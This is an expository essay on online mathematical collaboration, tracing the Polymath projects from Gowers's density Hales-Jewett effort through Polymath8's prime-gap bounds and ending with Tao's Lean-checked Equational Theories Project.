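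Gowers asked for short comments and welcomed ideas that were half-formed or probably wrong. He asked anyone who thought a question would take two weeks of private work to explain why it looked answerable and let the group try it first. Contributors were to present technical results as modules, short statements that others could use without understanding the proof. Gowers hoped that every big idea would break down into small ones, so that the group could solve the problem with "no single individual having to think all that hard". The comments would stay public as a record of who had contributed what, and any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym.

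### A theorem about tic-tac-toe

Gowers chose the *density Hales-Jewett theorem*, which is about tic-tac-toe boards with many dimensions. Each square has a label with one digit for each dimension, so on an ordinary board the square 23 is in row 2 and column 3. A *combinatorial line* is the three squares you get by replacing one or more digits of a label with x and letting x be 1, 2 and 3. The pattern 1x gives the top row, 11, 12, 13, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, doesn't count, because one digit rises while the other falls.

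A player can mark at most six of the nine squares without completing a line. Leaving out 11, 22 and 33 puts a gap in every line. Seven marks are too many, because each of the three rows needs its own gap. The group later worked out the largest possible number of marks for boards of up to six dimensions, and *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers* (Polymath, 2010) lists the results.

| Dimensions | Squares | Most marks without a line | Share of the board |
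|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 64% |
| 5 | 243 | 150 | 62% |
| 6 | 729 | 450 | 62% |

According to the theorem, the share in the last column falls toward zero as the number of dimensions grows. The same is true of boards with four or more squares to a side.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 with advanced tools from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof that worked directly with the squares and lines, at first only for boards with three squares to a side. He had carefully picked a theorem that was known to be true and was similar to several others with elementary proofs. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on a later project, describes the goal as "feasible-looking". Few research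 problems start with that much assurance, so this was a favorable test of the method.

### Thirty-seven days

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February 2009 with 38 observations about the problem. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project*, six people posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours. They were four mathematics professors, a graduate student and a high-school teacher.

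Gowers had suggested turning the lines into triangles in a network and applying a known theorem about triangles, though he already knew that the network had too few links for the theorem to work. Participants looked for ways around this problem, tried other strategies and held an online reading seminar on the difficult older papers. An early page of the Polymath wiki lists two outlines of a *density-increment* argument, one that ultimately failed and another that seemed to work.

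Suppose a player has marked 10 percent of an enormous board without completing a line. A density-increment argument shows that some smaller board inside it, which also has no complete line, must have a slightly higher share of marked squares. Repeating the argument on smaller and smaller boards keeps raising the share. The share cannot exceed 100 percent, so if the original board was large enough, the player must have completed a line after all. Klaus Roth had used this method on a related problem in the 1950s. The hard part was proving that the share always goes up.

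The proof does this by looking at squares the player has to leave empty. For example, changing the 3s in square 1323 to 1s gives 1121, and changing them to 2s gives 1222. The three squares form the line 1x2x, so a player who has marked 1121 and 1222 can't mark 1323. The squares ruled out this way form a fairly regular pattern. The player's marks have to avoid it, so they must be slightly more crowded elsewhere. The group then adapted a method that Miklós Ajtai and Endre Szemerédi had used in the 1970s to cut the more crowded region into smaller boards, at least one of which must have the higher share.

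The group therefore took the overall strategy and the method of cutting from earlier papers, and much of its work was working out how to adapt them to this problem. It is hard to credit one person with that, because the argument was scattered over hundreds of comments, but it is easier to trace who brought the contributions together. Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, had started contributing almost at once. In a sociological study of the project, *'[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions'*, Barany (2010) found that Gowers and Tao kept commenting on which ideas looked promising, and that this strongly shaped what the others worked on. Both also wrote summaries and decided when to open a new thread.

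On 10 March, after 37 days, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The proof didn't use the approach he had originally suggested, and it worked for boards of every size, which surprised him because larger boards had been much harder in similar problems. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, did most of the writing up.

Gowers compared the experience to driving a car instead of pushing it. He thought the group worked quickly partly because it noticed its mistakes early. A mathematician working alone may spend weeks on a calculation before discovering why it could not work, while in a group somebody may see the reason at once.

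In September 2012 three mathematicians working in the usual way, Pandelis Dodos, Vassilis Kanellopoulos and Konstantinos Tyros, published a proof of the same result in about ten pages. A note in *Unpublished texts*, a mathematician's online list, describes it as much shorter than Polymath's. The three had Polymath's proof to learn from, so their work doesn't show that three people could have found the first elementary proof as quickly.

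### The part that did split

Four days after the project began, Tao started a separate discussion about small boards on his own blog. This work produced the table above and similar figures for the *Moser problem*, in which the other kind of diagonal also counts as a line.

Finding one of these numbers means raising a lower limit and reducing an upper limit until they meet. For the Moser problem in six dimensions, a computer search found a way to place 353 marks without a line, and other programs showed that any placement of 362 marks would contain one. Participants kept lowering the upper limit until it reached 353. Someone could improve one limit without following the rest of the discussion, because a contribution needed only a number and an argument or program to support it. The wiki included a request for casual visitors to suggest ways to speed up the search program.

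So the project included both a decomposable task and a highly interdependent one. Gowers had designed his rules for the interdependent task, and participation in that task disappointed him.

### How many people it took

After seven weeks the two blogs had more than 1,000 mathematical comments, and the project's timeline credited 23 people with notable contributions, according to *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009). Gowers had expected dozens of regular contributors, but he said the number settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

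Rehmeyer (2010) reports in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* that 27 people commented on the search for the proof, but only about six stayed active once the participants had found a productive approach. They were all professional mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*.

They also had to think hard. O'Donnell spent four or five hours a day coming up with "some small idea or question to ask". Gowers worked long hours too, and afterwards he was no longer sure that a collective brain would spare its members the effort. Boris Bukh, who made important early contributions, stopped after a few days because the project took so much time and he felt he was duplicating other people's work. Another participant complained that it was "awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses", meaning Gowers and Tao. The two did the most to join the work together,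 but they may also have made it harder for others to keep contributing.

Just reading the discussion was a large job, because the comments on the proof came to about 170,000 words, or roughly 4,600 a day, and much of it was unfinished mathematics. The average comment was more than 200 words, so participants did not follow the rule about brevity very closely.

Gowers had expected many people to make small contributions, but he concluded that he had overlooked the need to understand the big picture before making even a small one. He wasn't sure whether this was true of all mathematical collaborations or only of the way he had organized this one. Proofs have lemmas, as programs have subroutines, and people can use a lemma without knowing how to prove it. He wondered what open-source programmers were doing that his group had not.

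Nielsen replied that a newcomer to an open-source project can read the current code without reading the arguments that led to it, whereas anyone joining Polymath had to read much of the earlier discussion. Software projects also keep lists of bugs, which give newcomers small, well-defined problems to start on. Without something similar, every new participant adds to what the others must read, and eventually people spend their time following the conversation instead of working on the problem. Nielsen compared this to Brooks's law and thought that Polymath was already near the limit.

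After Polymath's first week, Nielsen described a better arrangement, used in a chess match between Garry Kasparov and a large online team. Newcomers needed to know only the current position, and one player, Irina Krush, maintained a public tree of the team's analysis. Gowers suggested something like this for mathematics, a "proof-discovery tree" of web pages with the main strategy at the top and narrower questions branching below. His "ultimate fantasy" was that people would answer local questions until the tree added up to a proof, without anyone taking a global view.

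Nielsen's remedy would have reduced the reading, but an integrator would still have had to write the summaries and decide which questions were worth listing. That is harder for an unfinished proof than for software, because a driver calls kernel functions that already exist and work, while a lemma in a half-finished proof may turn out to be false, or become useless when the strategy changes. The discussion of small boards suggests that outsiders can contribute once somebody has found questions that will stay useful whatever happens elsewhere, but finding those questions was most of the problem in the search for the proof.

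Nielsen also pointed out that communities take time to grow. Six months after Torvalds announced Linux, its mailing list had only 196 people, and most of them were just watching. Polymath may have stayed small partly because it succeeded so quickly.

### What the comment counts show

Because every comment was public, researchers could study the project in unusual detail. In *The Polymath Project* (2011), Justin Cranshaw and Niki Kittur traced the connections among 1,228 comments from the first project and ranked the comments by their importance to the proof. Gowers and Tao wrote the most, and their comments were among the most highly rated. Cranshaw and Kittur concluded that leadership had mattered to the project's success. But nearly everyone had written something influential, and academic seniority did not predict whose comments mattered.

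This makes the six-person core look less self-sufficient. If Bukh or an amateur supplied an early idea and then left, a count of comments would hide that person's importance. But leaders who write summaries will have many connections to other comments, so their high ratings may partly reflect summarizing rather than their own ideas.

*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compared the research projects with the *mini-polymaths*, in which Tao invited people to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Both used the same format and each drew dozens of people, but everyone knew that the Olympiad problems had solutions. A smaller group dominated the research projects than dominated the mini-polymaths.

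Gowers's diagnosis would explain this. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) points out that participants in a mini-polymath could trust that the problem needed no advanced mathematics. They therefore had much less to learn before contributing. But speed may also have mattered, because the group solved the 2010 Olympiad problem on the day the discussion opened, so people had little time to get tired and leave.

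Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether anyone could recognize a breakthrough in a research discussion as it happened. They had software and graduate students in applied mathematics try to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The software did better than chance and about as well as the students. A comment's wording was a better guide than other people's reactions to it. The students weren't experts in these problems, so Gowers or Tao might have done much better. Still, the result suggests that recognizing good ideas took specialized knowledge, which would make it hard to hand that job to a larger group.

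Gargiulo and colleagues studied five projects that had led to published work, with between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of the five, the most active tenth of the authors wrote about 80 percent of the posts. In Polymath4 it took the most active fifth. The number of posts grew roughly as

posts ∝ (people active)^1.46,

so doubling the number of people active on a given day went with about 2.75 times as many posts. They also scored each post for innovation. A post scored well if it used mathematical terms that had been rare in the discussion and that later posts picked up.

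| Project | Exponent for posts | Contributors who stood out for innovative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | 1.30 | The most active |
| Polymath4 | 1.22 | The most active |
| Polymath5 | 1.46 | Occasional contributors |
| Polymath8 | 1.65 | The most active |
| Polymath15 | 1.50 | The group just below the most active |

An exponent above 1 doesn't mean that a bigger group makes faster progress. This method has the same weakness as the open-source studies that counted only active developers, since an exciting idea can bring more people to the blog and make each of them write more. Posts are also a worse measure of output than software changes, because nobody has to accept them. A flawed proof that attracted ten corrections would look more productive than a sound one that attracted two messages of congratulation. The innovation score has a similar problem, because a mistaken approach that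 occupied everybody for a month would score very well.

A better measure would record how each post affected the proof. *CrowdMath* (2026), a data set from a program that Polymath inspired, labels each post by whether it raises a useful question, makes progress, completes a proof or contains a serious error. With labels like these, researchers could at least count progress separately from conversation.

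Gargiulo and colleagues also left out the projects that contributors had abandoned early, because these had too little data to analyze. As a result, they can't say what distinguishes a successful project. If a small core also wrote most of the posts in the abandoned projects, then having such a core doesn't explain why the other projects succeeded. Publication is also an imperfect test of success, because two of the five projects, Polymath4 and Polymath5, did not reach their original goals.

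### Running out of ideas

The Polymath wiki lists 16 numbered projects that began between 2009 and 2018, and few of them ended as decisively as the first. Barany thought the success of later projects had depended on whether their managers and contributors kept participating. Rehmeyer, writing in the same year, said a couple had petered out when the participants ran out of new ideas. Both descriptions could fit the same project, since people have little reason to keep visiting a blog where nothing is happening. Better recruitment would help a project much more if it lacked people than if it lacked ideas.

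Polymath4, which began in August 2009, looked for a fast way to find large prime numbers without relying on chance. A computer can easily find a 100-digit prime by testing random numbers, because about one in 230 numbers of that size is prime. But nobody could prove that a fixed procedure would succeed in a reasonable time. The best proven method took close to the square root of the prime in steps, or about 10^50 for a 100-digit prime.

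The group wanted to reduce the number of steps to a modest power of the number of digits, but it never came close. It did find a way to determine whether a range of numbers contains an odd or even number of primes in slightly fewer steps than the square root. A range with an odd number of primes contains at least one, and one of its halves must also contain an odd number of primes, so repeated halving would lead to a prime. The group still lacked a quick way to find such a range, and it published the method as a partial result.

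Polymath7, which began in June 2012, tried to prove the *hot spots conjecture* for triangles whose angles are all less than 90 degrees. According to the conjecture, if a metal plate is heated unevenly and loses no heat to its surroundings, its hottest and coldest points will generally move to the edge as the temperature evens out. The project ended without a proof. In 2020, two mathematicians, Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal, proved the conjecture for all triangles.

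The stalled projects had eminent leaders, since Tao helped run both and Gowers started Polymath5. But they lacked the first project's assurance that the result was true and that a proof of the right kind was probably within reach. Inverse's *Dream Teams* quotes Kittur calling the first project "a bit of a perfect storm" because it came when people were trying out new ways to collaborate online. The format still has supporters. In April 2026, Kalai (2026) reported in *Polymath News and AI* that Gowers had proposed a new project. Kalai also announced plans with two colleagues to run others that would include AI.

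### What Polymath5 left behind

In January 2010 Gowers started Polymath5 on a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in the 1930s. The problem concerns endless lists of +1s and −1s. Given such a list, one picks a step, such as 3, and adds up the entries in positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, stopping at any point. Erdős conjectured that for every list and every limit, some choice of step and stopping point gives a total further from zero than the limit.

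In the list +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total never exceeds 1. But a step of 2, which takes every second entry, picks out only the −1s, so that total falls forever. A list has to be balanced for every step at once, which soon becomes difficult. If no total may go beyond 1 in either direction, the longest possible list has 11 entries.

The group began with computer experiments. With a limit of 2, it found lists of 1,124 entries, which showed that a proof could not rely on small cases. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to prove that the longest such list has 1,160 entries. A computer search is much easier to share than the search for a proof, but it settled the question for only one limit.

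The experiments were still useful because the long lists had clear patterns. Many were nearly *multiplicative*. In a multiplicative list, the entry in position 6 is the product of the entries in positions 2 and 3, and the same rule holds for every other product of positions. Changing the step in such a list either leaves the totals unchanged or reverses their signs, so it is enough to study the totals for a step of 1.

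One multiplicative list shows why the conjecture was so hard to prove. Each entry is +1 if the last nonzero digit of its position in base 3 is 1, and −1 if that digit is 2. The first n entries add up to the number of 1s in n's base-3 form. This total grows without limit, but so slowly that it never exceeds 13 in the first million entries. A proof had to be precise enough to establish growth that slow.

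Polymath5 did not find a proof, and its activity had stopped by the end of 2012. But it had proved that if any list violated the conjecture, there would also be a multiplicative list, of a more general and partly random kind, whose totals stayed small on average. It had also found an argument that ruled out multiplicative lists resembling the base-3 example, but it could not rule out all the others.

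The means of doing so came from elsewhere. Early in 2015 Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł made a breakthrough in estimating how multiplicative functions behave over short ranges of numbers. Tao built on their work to prove a theorem about the values of such functions at nearby numbers. That September Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, suggested in a comment that such results might be connected to the Erdős problem.

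Tao completed a proof within weeks. He used the group's reduction to replace an arbitrary list with a multiplicative one. His new theorem showed that this list would have to resemble the base-3 example or one of its relatives, and an extension of the group's other argument ruled those out. Two of the three main ingredients came from a project that had been inactive for almost three years. Each was the kind of module Gowers had asked for in his rules, a definite statement that someone could later combine with new results.

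Tao had taken part in Polymath5 himself, so he did not have to learn its work from the wiki. Stroinski's comment is a better example of what Gowers had hoped for, since it was a short, tentative suggestion that helped someone else see a connection. But it was useful because Tao already understood both sides of that connection. A larger group would probably not have solved the problem in 2012 unless one of its members had first proved the theorem the solution needed, which no one had yet proved.

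## Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

Polymath8 began in June 2013, three weeks after Yitang Zhang announced a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70,000,000 of each other. Zhang had worked alone and had published little in the field for more than a decade. Polymath8 built on his theorem, whereas Polymath5 had lacked a theorem of this kind to start from.

This was a step toward proving the *twin prime conjecture*, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2, as 11 and 13 do. The step was larger than it may look, because primes thin out as numbers grow. Among numbers with about 30 million digits, the average gap between neighboring primes reaches 70,000,000, and it keeps growing after that. Zhang showed that there are nevertheless infinitely many pairs closer than his limit.

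Green (2014), in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, describes Zhang's proof as a combination of two older bodies of work. In 2005 Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım found a method, now called GPY, that would give bounded gaps if someone could prove that primes are spread evenly enough among the possible remainders on division. In the 1980s Bombieri, Fouvry, Friedlander and Iwaniec proved results of about the right strength, but with technical restrictions that seemed to rule out combining them with GPY. Zhang modified both so that they could be combined.

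Motohashi and Pintz had already published an equivalent change to the GPY half, so other people could find that part. There is no record of anyone else making the other change, although specialists had known for eight years what they were missing.

### From estimates to a gap

Zhang moved a fixed pattern of numbers along the number line, looking for places where it contained at least two primes. The pattern (0, 2, 6) placed at 11 gives the primes 11, 13 and 17. The pattern (0, 2, 4) gives three primes only when placed at 3, where it gives 3, 5 and 7, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.

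A pattern of k numbers is an *admissible k-tuple* if no prime creates an obstacle like this, meaning that for every prime p, dividing the numbers by p leaves at least one of the p possible remainders missing. Dividing 0, 2 and 4 by 3 leaves 0, 2 and 1, which are all the possible remainders, so that pattern fails. Dividing 0, 2 and 6 by 3 leaves 0, 2 and 0, so 1 is missing and the pattern passes. Larger primes need no checking here, since three numbers can't leave five or more different remainders.

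Nobody knows how to prove that n, n + 2 and n + 6 are all prime infinitely often. Zhang proved a weaker result for much longer tuples, showing that any admissible tuple of 3,500,000 numbers can be shifted to infinitely many positions where at least two of its numbers are prime. Those two primes can't be farther apart than the ends of the tuple, so its width is a bound on the gap.

The size of the tuple depends on how evenly mathematicians can prove the primes are spread. Apart from 2 and 5, primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and something similar should hold for divisors other than 10. It becomes harder to prove as the divisors grow. For primes up to X, a standard theorem covers almost all divisors up to about X^θ with θ = 1/2. In Green's account of GPY, a tuple of k numbers is large enough if

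2θ > (1 + 1/√k)².

With θ = 1/2 the left side is exactly 1, so no k is large enough to satisfy the inequality. Zhang raised θ to 1/2 + 1/584 for divisors without large prime factors, which was enough. The smallest k that works is then 341,640. Zhang needed a k ten times as large because he handled this step less efficiently.

The last step is to find a narrow admissible tuple of the required size. Any k consecutive primes larger than k form an admissible tuple, and Zhang built his this way. The width of a good tuple is roughly k times the natural logarithm of k. Better estimates allow a smaller k, which gives a narrower tuple and so a smaller gap, usually written H.

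### Five groups in a line

Zhang had made no attempt to find the smallest possible bound, so other people started lowering it at once. Mark Lewko got it down to 63,374,611 in an offhand comment on a mathematics website, and T. S. Trudgian reached 59,874,594 in a short preprint. Scott Morrison then posted 59,470,640 on a blog, where readers added improvements. Tao meant to spend only a few minutes on the bound. He was in the middle of research that might take years, and ten minutes of work on the bound could earn him a world record, if only briefly.

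In *Polymath proposal*, Tao (2013) suggested turning this into an organized project with three fairly independent parts: finding narrower tuples, getting a smaller k from the same estimates, and improving those estimates. Tao could see from the start where the problem would split up, whereas Gowers had wanted to test a crowd on a problem that did not.

Morrison worried that a public project might discourage people already working in private. Tao thought it might save them some duplicated effort, because they could leave the search for a smaller number to the project and develop Zhang's ideas in other directions. Several preprints did this over the next few months.

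Within about two weeks, the work on the estimates had itself split into three parts. Tao compares this arrangement to a factory production line in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, a collection of participants' recollections.

| Group | Its job | What it handed on |
|---|---|---|
| Type I and II | Improve two of the three kinds of estimate in Zhang's proof | A stronger estimate |
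| Type III | Improve the remaining kind, which used more exotic mathematics | A stronger estimate |
| Combinatorics | Merge these into one statement about how evenly primes are spread | One short inequality |
| Sieve | Convert that inequality into a tuple size | The number k |
| Tuples | Find the narrowest admissible tuple of that size | The number H |

The later interfaces carried very little information. The sieve group needed only an inequality such as 348ϖ + 68δ < 1, in which ϖ measures how far the estimates go beyond θ = 1/2 and δ limits the size of the divisors' prime factors, and the tuples group needed only k. Andrew Sutherland, a researcher at MIT who was not an expert in this branch of number theory, noticed that finding tuples was a self-contained problem of a kind he knew. He ran a few computations, posted the results and ended up spending most of his summer on the project.

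Polymath8's *Bounded gaps between primes*, the group's dated record, shows how quickly the group could carry an improvement through to the bound. On 14 June, k was 22,949 and the bound was 248,898. On 15 June, Tao found a way to get more out of the Type III estimates, which raised the limit on ϖ from about 1/828 to 1/348. A participant who went by v08ltu converted this into a k of 6,330. Gergely Harcos, a number theorist in Budapest, reduced it by one, and Sutherland found a tuple of that size only 60,830 wide. Within the day, the 2.4-fold improvement in ϖ had cut k by a factor of 3.6 and the bound by a factor of 4.1.

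Mistakes passed from one stage to the next just as easily. On 7 June Zhi-Wei Sun of Nanjing University posted a bound of 116,386, provided that a newly suggested k of 11,018 was correct. But the group had to retract many of that day's results because of problems in a new preprint by Pintz, and the next day it confirmed a k of 26,024 instead. Even if Sun had made no mistakes himself, nobody could use his bound. The group marked unconfirmed figures with question marks so that people working on later stages could start using them without mistaking them for settled results.

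| Date in 2013 | k | Bound on the gap | Main source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's theorem |
| 30 May | 3,500,000 | 57,554,086 | Narrower tuples |
| 4 June | 341,640 | 4,788,240 | A more efficient way to get k from the estimates |
| 5 June | 34,429 | 387,974 | The best possible version of that step |
| 14 June | 22,949 | 248,898 | Tighter estimates |
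| 15 June | 6,329 | 60,830 | A better Type III estimate |
| 21 June | 1,467 | 12,042 | Pintz's improved sieve and a new estimate |
| 27 July | 632 | 4,680 | Further new estimates |

The tenfold drop in k on 5 June came from solving an optimization problem in the GPY method. Readers soon pointed out that Farkas, Pintz and Révész had already solved it, and that Conrey had solved it earlier still without publishing. Gowers had hoped a large group would bring this benefit, among others.

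Finding narrower tuples was the easiest work to join, but it had the smallest effect on the result. By the end of May, it had reduced the bound by 18 percent at Zhang's original k. The bound then fell by a factor of more than 12,000, and nearly all of that fall came from reducing k. Each time k dropped, the tuples group had to discard its old records and start on a new size. Wouter Castryck, a member of the group, enjoyed the new challenges but admits he was somewhat disappointed when k became so small that the group's methods were superfluous. By 21 June, the answer for the current k was already in tables of narrow tuples that Thomas Engelsma had computed more than ten years earlier.

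By the end of June, a database listed the best known tuple for every k up to 5,000, and a few lines of code could calculate k from an estimate. Tao recalls that the Type I estimates were then the only major source of further improvement. Extra volunteers for the other groups would have made little difference. Reaching the bound of 4,680 took several more weeks of new ideas about the estimates.

### Checking 163 pages

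The participants' combined arguments filled a 163-page paper, about three times as long as Zhang's. They wrote it in parallel too, with different people taking different sections. The length surprised Tao because nobody had needed to absorb the whole argument during the research.

That made the research manageable but left some authors in an awkward position. Castryck learned a good deal about the other parts of the proof from the blog, but he did not master every detail and found this "somewhat uncomfortable" for a coauthor. He suspected that it resulted from working like a production line.

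Emmanuel Kowalski, a professor at ETH Zurich, felt obliged to read everything because his name was attached to the project. He planned a quick review but ended up checking all 163 pages line by line and recalculating every numerical constant. He found one minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees later found a few more. He thought this was an exceptionally small number. He warned that a paper of this kind written without "a strong guiding hand like Tao's" could have serious errors if its authors worked separately and none of them fully mastered the argument.

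Blanch's checkers in New York had needed only subtraction, but Kowalski had to know much of the subject already, and one person had to read the whole paper in order. Software can now do some of this checking. Axiom Math's *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* (2026), for example, is a proof written for Lean, a program that checks every step.

Tao guided the project, opening 21 of the 24 discussion threads it had started by late November 2013, including explanations of each kind of estimate. He also worked on the sieve and made several of the largest improvements. Perhaps a dozen or two people took an active part, more than the six or so who stayed with the search for the first Polymath proof. Kowalski thought the project was still closer to an ordinary collaboration that anyone could join than to the crowd Gowers had imagined.

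Sutherland gives four reasons why the project worked. The problem was famous, so recruiting was easy. The bound gave everyone a clear measure of progress. The problem split into nearly independent parts, so when one slowed down another might speed up. The project had a leader who could see the whole picture and was good at organizing and motivating people. Sutherland claims only that these four were enough in this case, not that a project needs them all.

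His list fits the evidence, though it comes from someone for whom the project went well. Two of the people who wrote recollections had only watched, but none had tried to contribute and given up. Tao's leadership can't fully explain the project's success, since he also helped run Polymath4 and Polymath7, which missed their goals. Neither of those projects had a number that small technical improvements could lower every few days.

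### Maynard's shortcut

James Maynard had been studying closely related problems as a graduate student when Zhang's paper appeared. He read some of the project's posts but stayed away from its work because he did not want to compete with it. He then returned to some ideas he had had several months earlier for changing the GPY method and saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him. On 23 October 2013, while the Polymath participants were proofreading their paper, he announced a bound of 700 at a conference. He soon reduced it to 600, using a tuple of only 105 numbers.

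The GPY method gives each position of the tuple a weight, which is meant to be large where many of the numbers are likely to be prime. It calculates this weight from the divisors of the product of all k numbers. Maynard's weights treat the divisors of each number separately, which allows a much wider choice of good weights. With the best weights, a large enough tuple works even if θ is no greater than 1/2.

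Maynard could therefore use the standard theorem about remainders and skip the new estimates, which were the hardest part of Zhang's proof and which three of the five Polymath groups had produced. He also proved for the first time that there are infinitely many sets of three, four or any other number of primes in which all the primes lie within some fixed distance of each other.

This is mixed evidence about the group. One person had improved on Polymath8's bound by a factor of almost eight with a simpler argument. Each group had been trying to strengthen its own part of Zhang's proof, and nobody had the job of looking for a shorter one. The bound was an excellent measure of progress within one approach, but it could not show that a different approach would be better.

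Maynard was not irreplaceable either, because Tao was independently reaching similar conclusions. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* describes Tao's numerical result as slightly weaker. If Maynard had been working on something else that autumn, the bound would probably still have fallen well below 4,680 within months.

But Tao had spent the summer working on the project's sieve, and Maynard had been reading its posts. Since the new method did not need Zhang's estimates, someone could in principle have found it at any time after 2005. No one is known to have done so for eight years, and then two people did within a few months of each other. That may be a coincidence, especially as some of Maynard's ideas were older than the project. Zhang's theorem and the excitement that followed may also have led the right people to look at the GPY method again.

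### The joint second phase

Tao, Maynard and the other participants agreed to publish the two results separately and then work together. They hoped to combine Maynard's weights with the group's estimates, but this proved difficult for the gap between two neighboring primes. The group's earlier division of work into successive steps was of little use for this problem, and the second phase took a different approach.

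Much of the progress came from computation. The participants cut the bound from 600 to 300 by making Maynard's programs more efficient and running them on more powerful machines. By the spring of 2014 they had reached 246, and any further reduction seemed to require an enormous amount of computing.

They also tried to find how small the bound could be if a widely believed but unproved conjecture about remainders were true. Maynard had already reached 12 this way. To do better, the group had to raise a measure of the weights' efficiency above 2. They raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. After several weeks they stumbled on a trick that allowed a slightly wider choice of weights in exchange for a small loss. This raised the measure to 2.018 and lowered the bound to 8, although they had to assume a stronger form of the conjecture. More work of the same kind lowered the bound to 6,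 which is the limit for methods of this type.

Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University, mostly asked questions and pointed out small corrections during the first phase. He became fully active after Maynard sent him some of the original code. One morning he realized a construction the group was attempting would contradict that same limit, and the experts worked out the mathematics behind his remark. Maynard thought his half-finished ideas had probably helped more than polished versions would have a few days later, though some looked rather stupid in hindsight.

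Both men knew that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit for a paper published under a collective name. Maynard accepted this partly because people already associated the project with his earlier work. Other junior mathematicians had less protection, which may have kept some from taking part.

### Faster, or more than that

A skeptic could say that Polymath8 only sped up a series of small improvements. Lewko, Trudgian and Morrison had started lowering the bound before the project existed, and Pintz worked through Zhang's constants on his own. Without Polymath8 they would presumably have continued, with more duplication and perhaps more mistakes. In the Chinese news report *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026), Tao recalled that time pressure early in the race had led authors to cut corners in explaining and checking their work. Polymath8's bound of 4,680 stood for less than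 three months.

Philippe Michel, a professor in Lausanne, gives the best evidence for a larger effect. He, Kowalski, Étienne Fouvry and Paul Nelson found a simpler and stronger approach to the Type III estimates and contributed it to the project. Michel thinks that without the project they would very probably never have made such a technical improvement public, and would most likely have forgotten it. Kowalski agrees with the mathematician Régis de la Bretèche that many small improvements to Zhang's work would have appeared much more slowly without the project, and adds that after Maynard's breakthrough they might not have appeared at all.

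Michel can't be certain what he and his colleagues would have done, but he should know better than anyone. His account shows that the project brought out work that would otherwise have stayed private. Within months, Maynard's method made that work unnecessary for bounding the gap, so in 2014 one could reasonably have called it a short-lived technical achievement.

Polymath8's bound of 246 stood for twelve years, until Julia Stadlmann, who had worked on the problem for two years without AI, lowered it to 240 in August 2026. *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, built on her work to reach 212. OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* gave a bound of 186, proved by the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Romyar Sharifi's *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), produced by prompting the same model, lowered the bound slightly further.

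The proof of the bound of 186 combines Stadlmann's estimates with those from Polymath8's first phase, which allows a wider choice of weights in a sieve of the kind Maynard introduced. The Polymath8 participants had tried a similar combination in 2013 and found it too difficult. Others could still use their estimates because they published the long paper even after Maynard had improved on its main bound.

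## The Equational Theories Project and the Busy Beaver Challenge

Polymath8 relied on Emmanuel Kowalski to read its 163-page paper line by line. Nobody could have done that for the *Equational Theories Project*, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024 with a list of more than 22 million yes-or-no questions. More than fifty people around the world took part, and most of them didn't know each other well. They used Lean, a program that checks proofs (a *proof assistant*), to check and combine their work.

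### Twenty-two million questions

The project was about operations that combine two things to give a third, such as adding two numbers or taking their average. A set with such an operation is a *magma*, and mathematicians write the operation as ◇ when they don't want to assume anything about it. A *law* is an equation that holds whichever elements the letters stand for. The commutative law, for example, is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z.

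*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

Some of the implications are very easy to prove. The constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, means that the operation always gives the same result. Replacing z with y and w with x turns it into the commutative law, so the first law implies the second.

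A single counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. *Case Study* (2026), a paper about finding counterexamples by computer, uses averaging to show that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Averaging is commutative because the order of two numbers doesn't affect their average. But it isn't associative, since averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

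### How logic shortened the list

The contributors could derive most answers from others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C, because A would then imply C too. An answer about two laws also holds for their mirror images, which reverse the order of the operation. The project therefore needed only 10,657 direct proofs and 586,925 direct refutations, which together cover 2.7 percent of the questions.

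Much of the saving came from laws that hold only in a magma with one element. The law x = y ◇ z is an example. Its right side doesn't contain x, so every element must equal y ◇ z, which means there can be only one element. All 4,694 laws hold in a one-element magma, so this law implies every other law. The project found 1,496 such laws, and they account for about 7 million of the 8.2 million true implications.

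One magma can also refute many implications, because no law that it obeys can imply a law that it breaks. A magma that obeyed 100 of the laws and broke the other 4,594 would refute 459,400 implications.

Computers found most of the direct answers. According to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026), automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, found a short proof of every true implication. Every true implication has a proof made of finitely many substitutions, so a systematic search will eventually find one.

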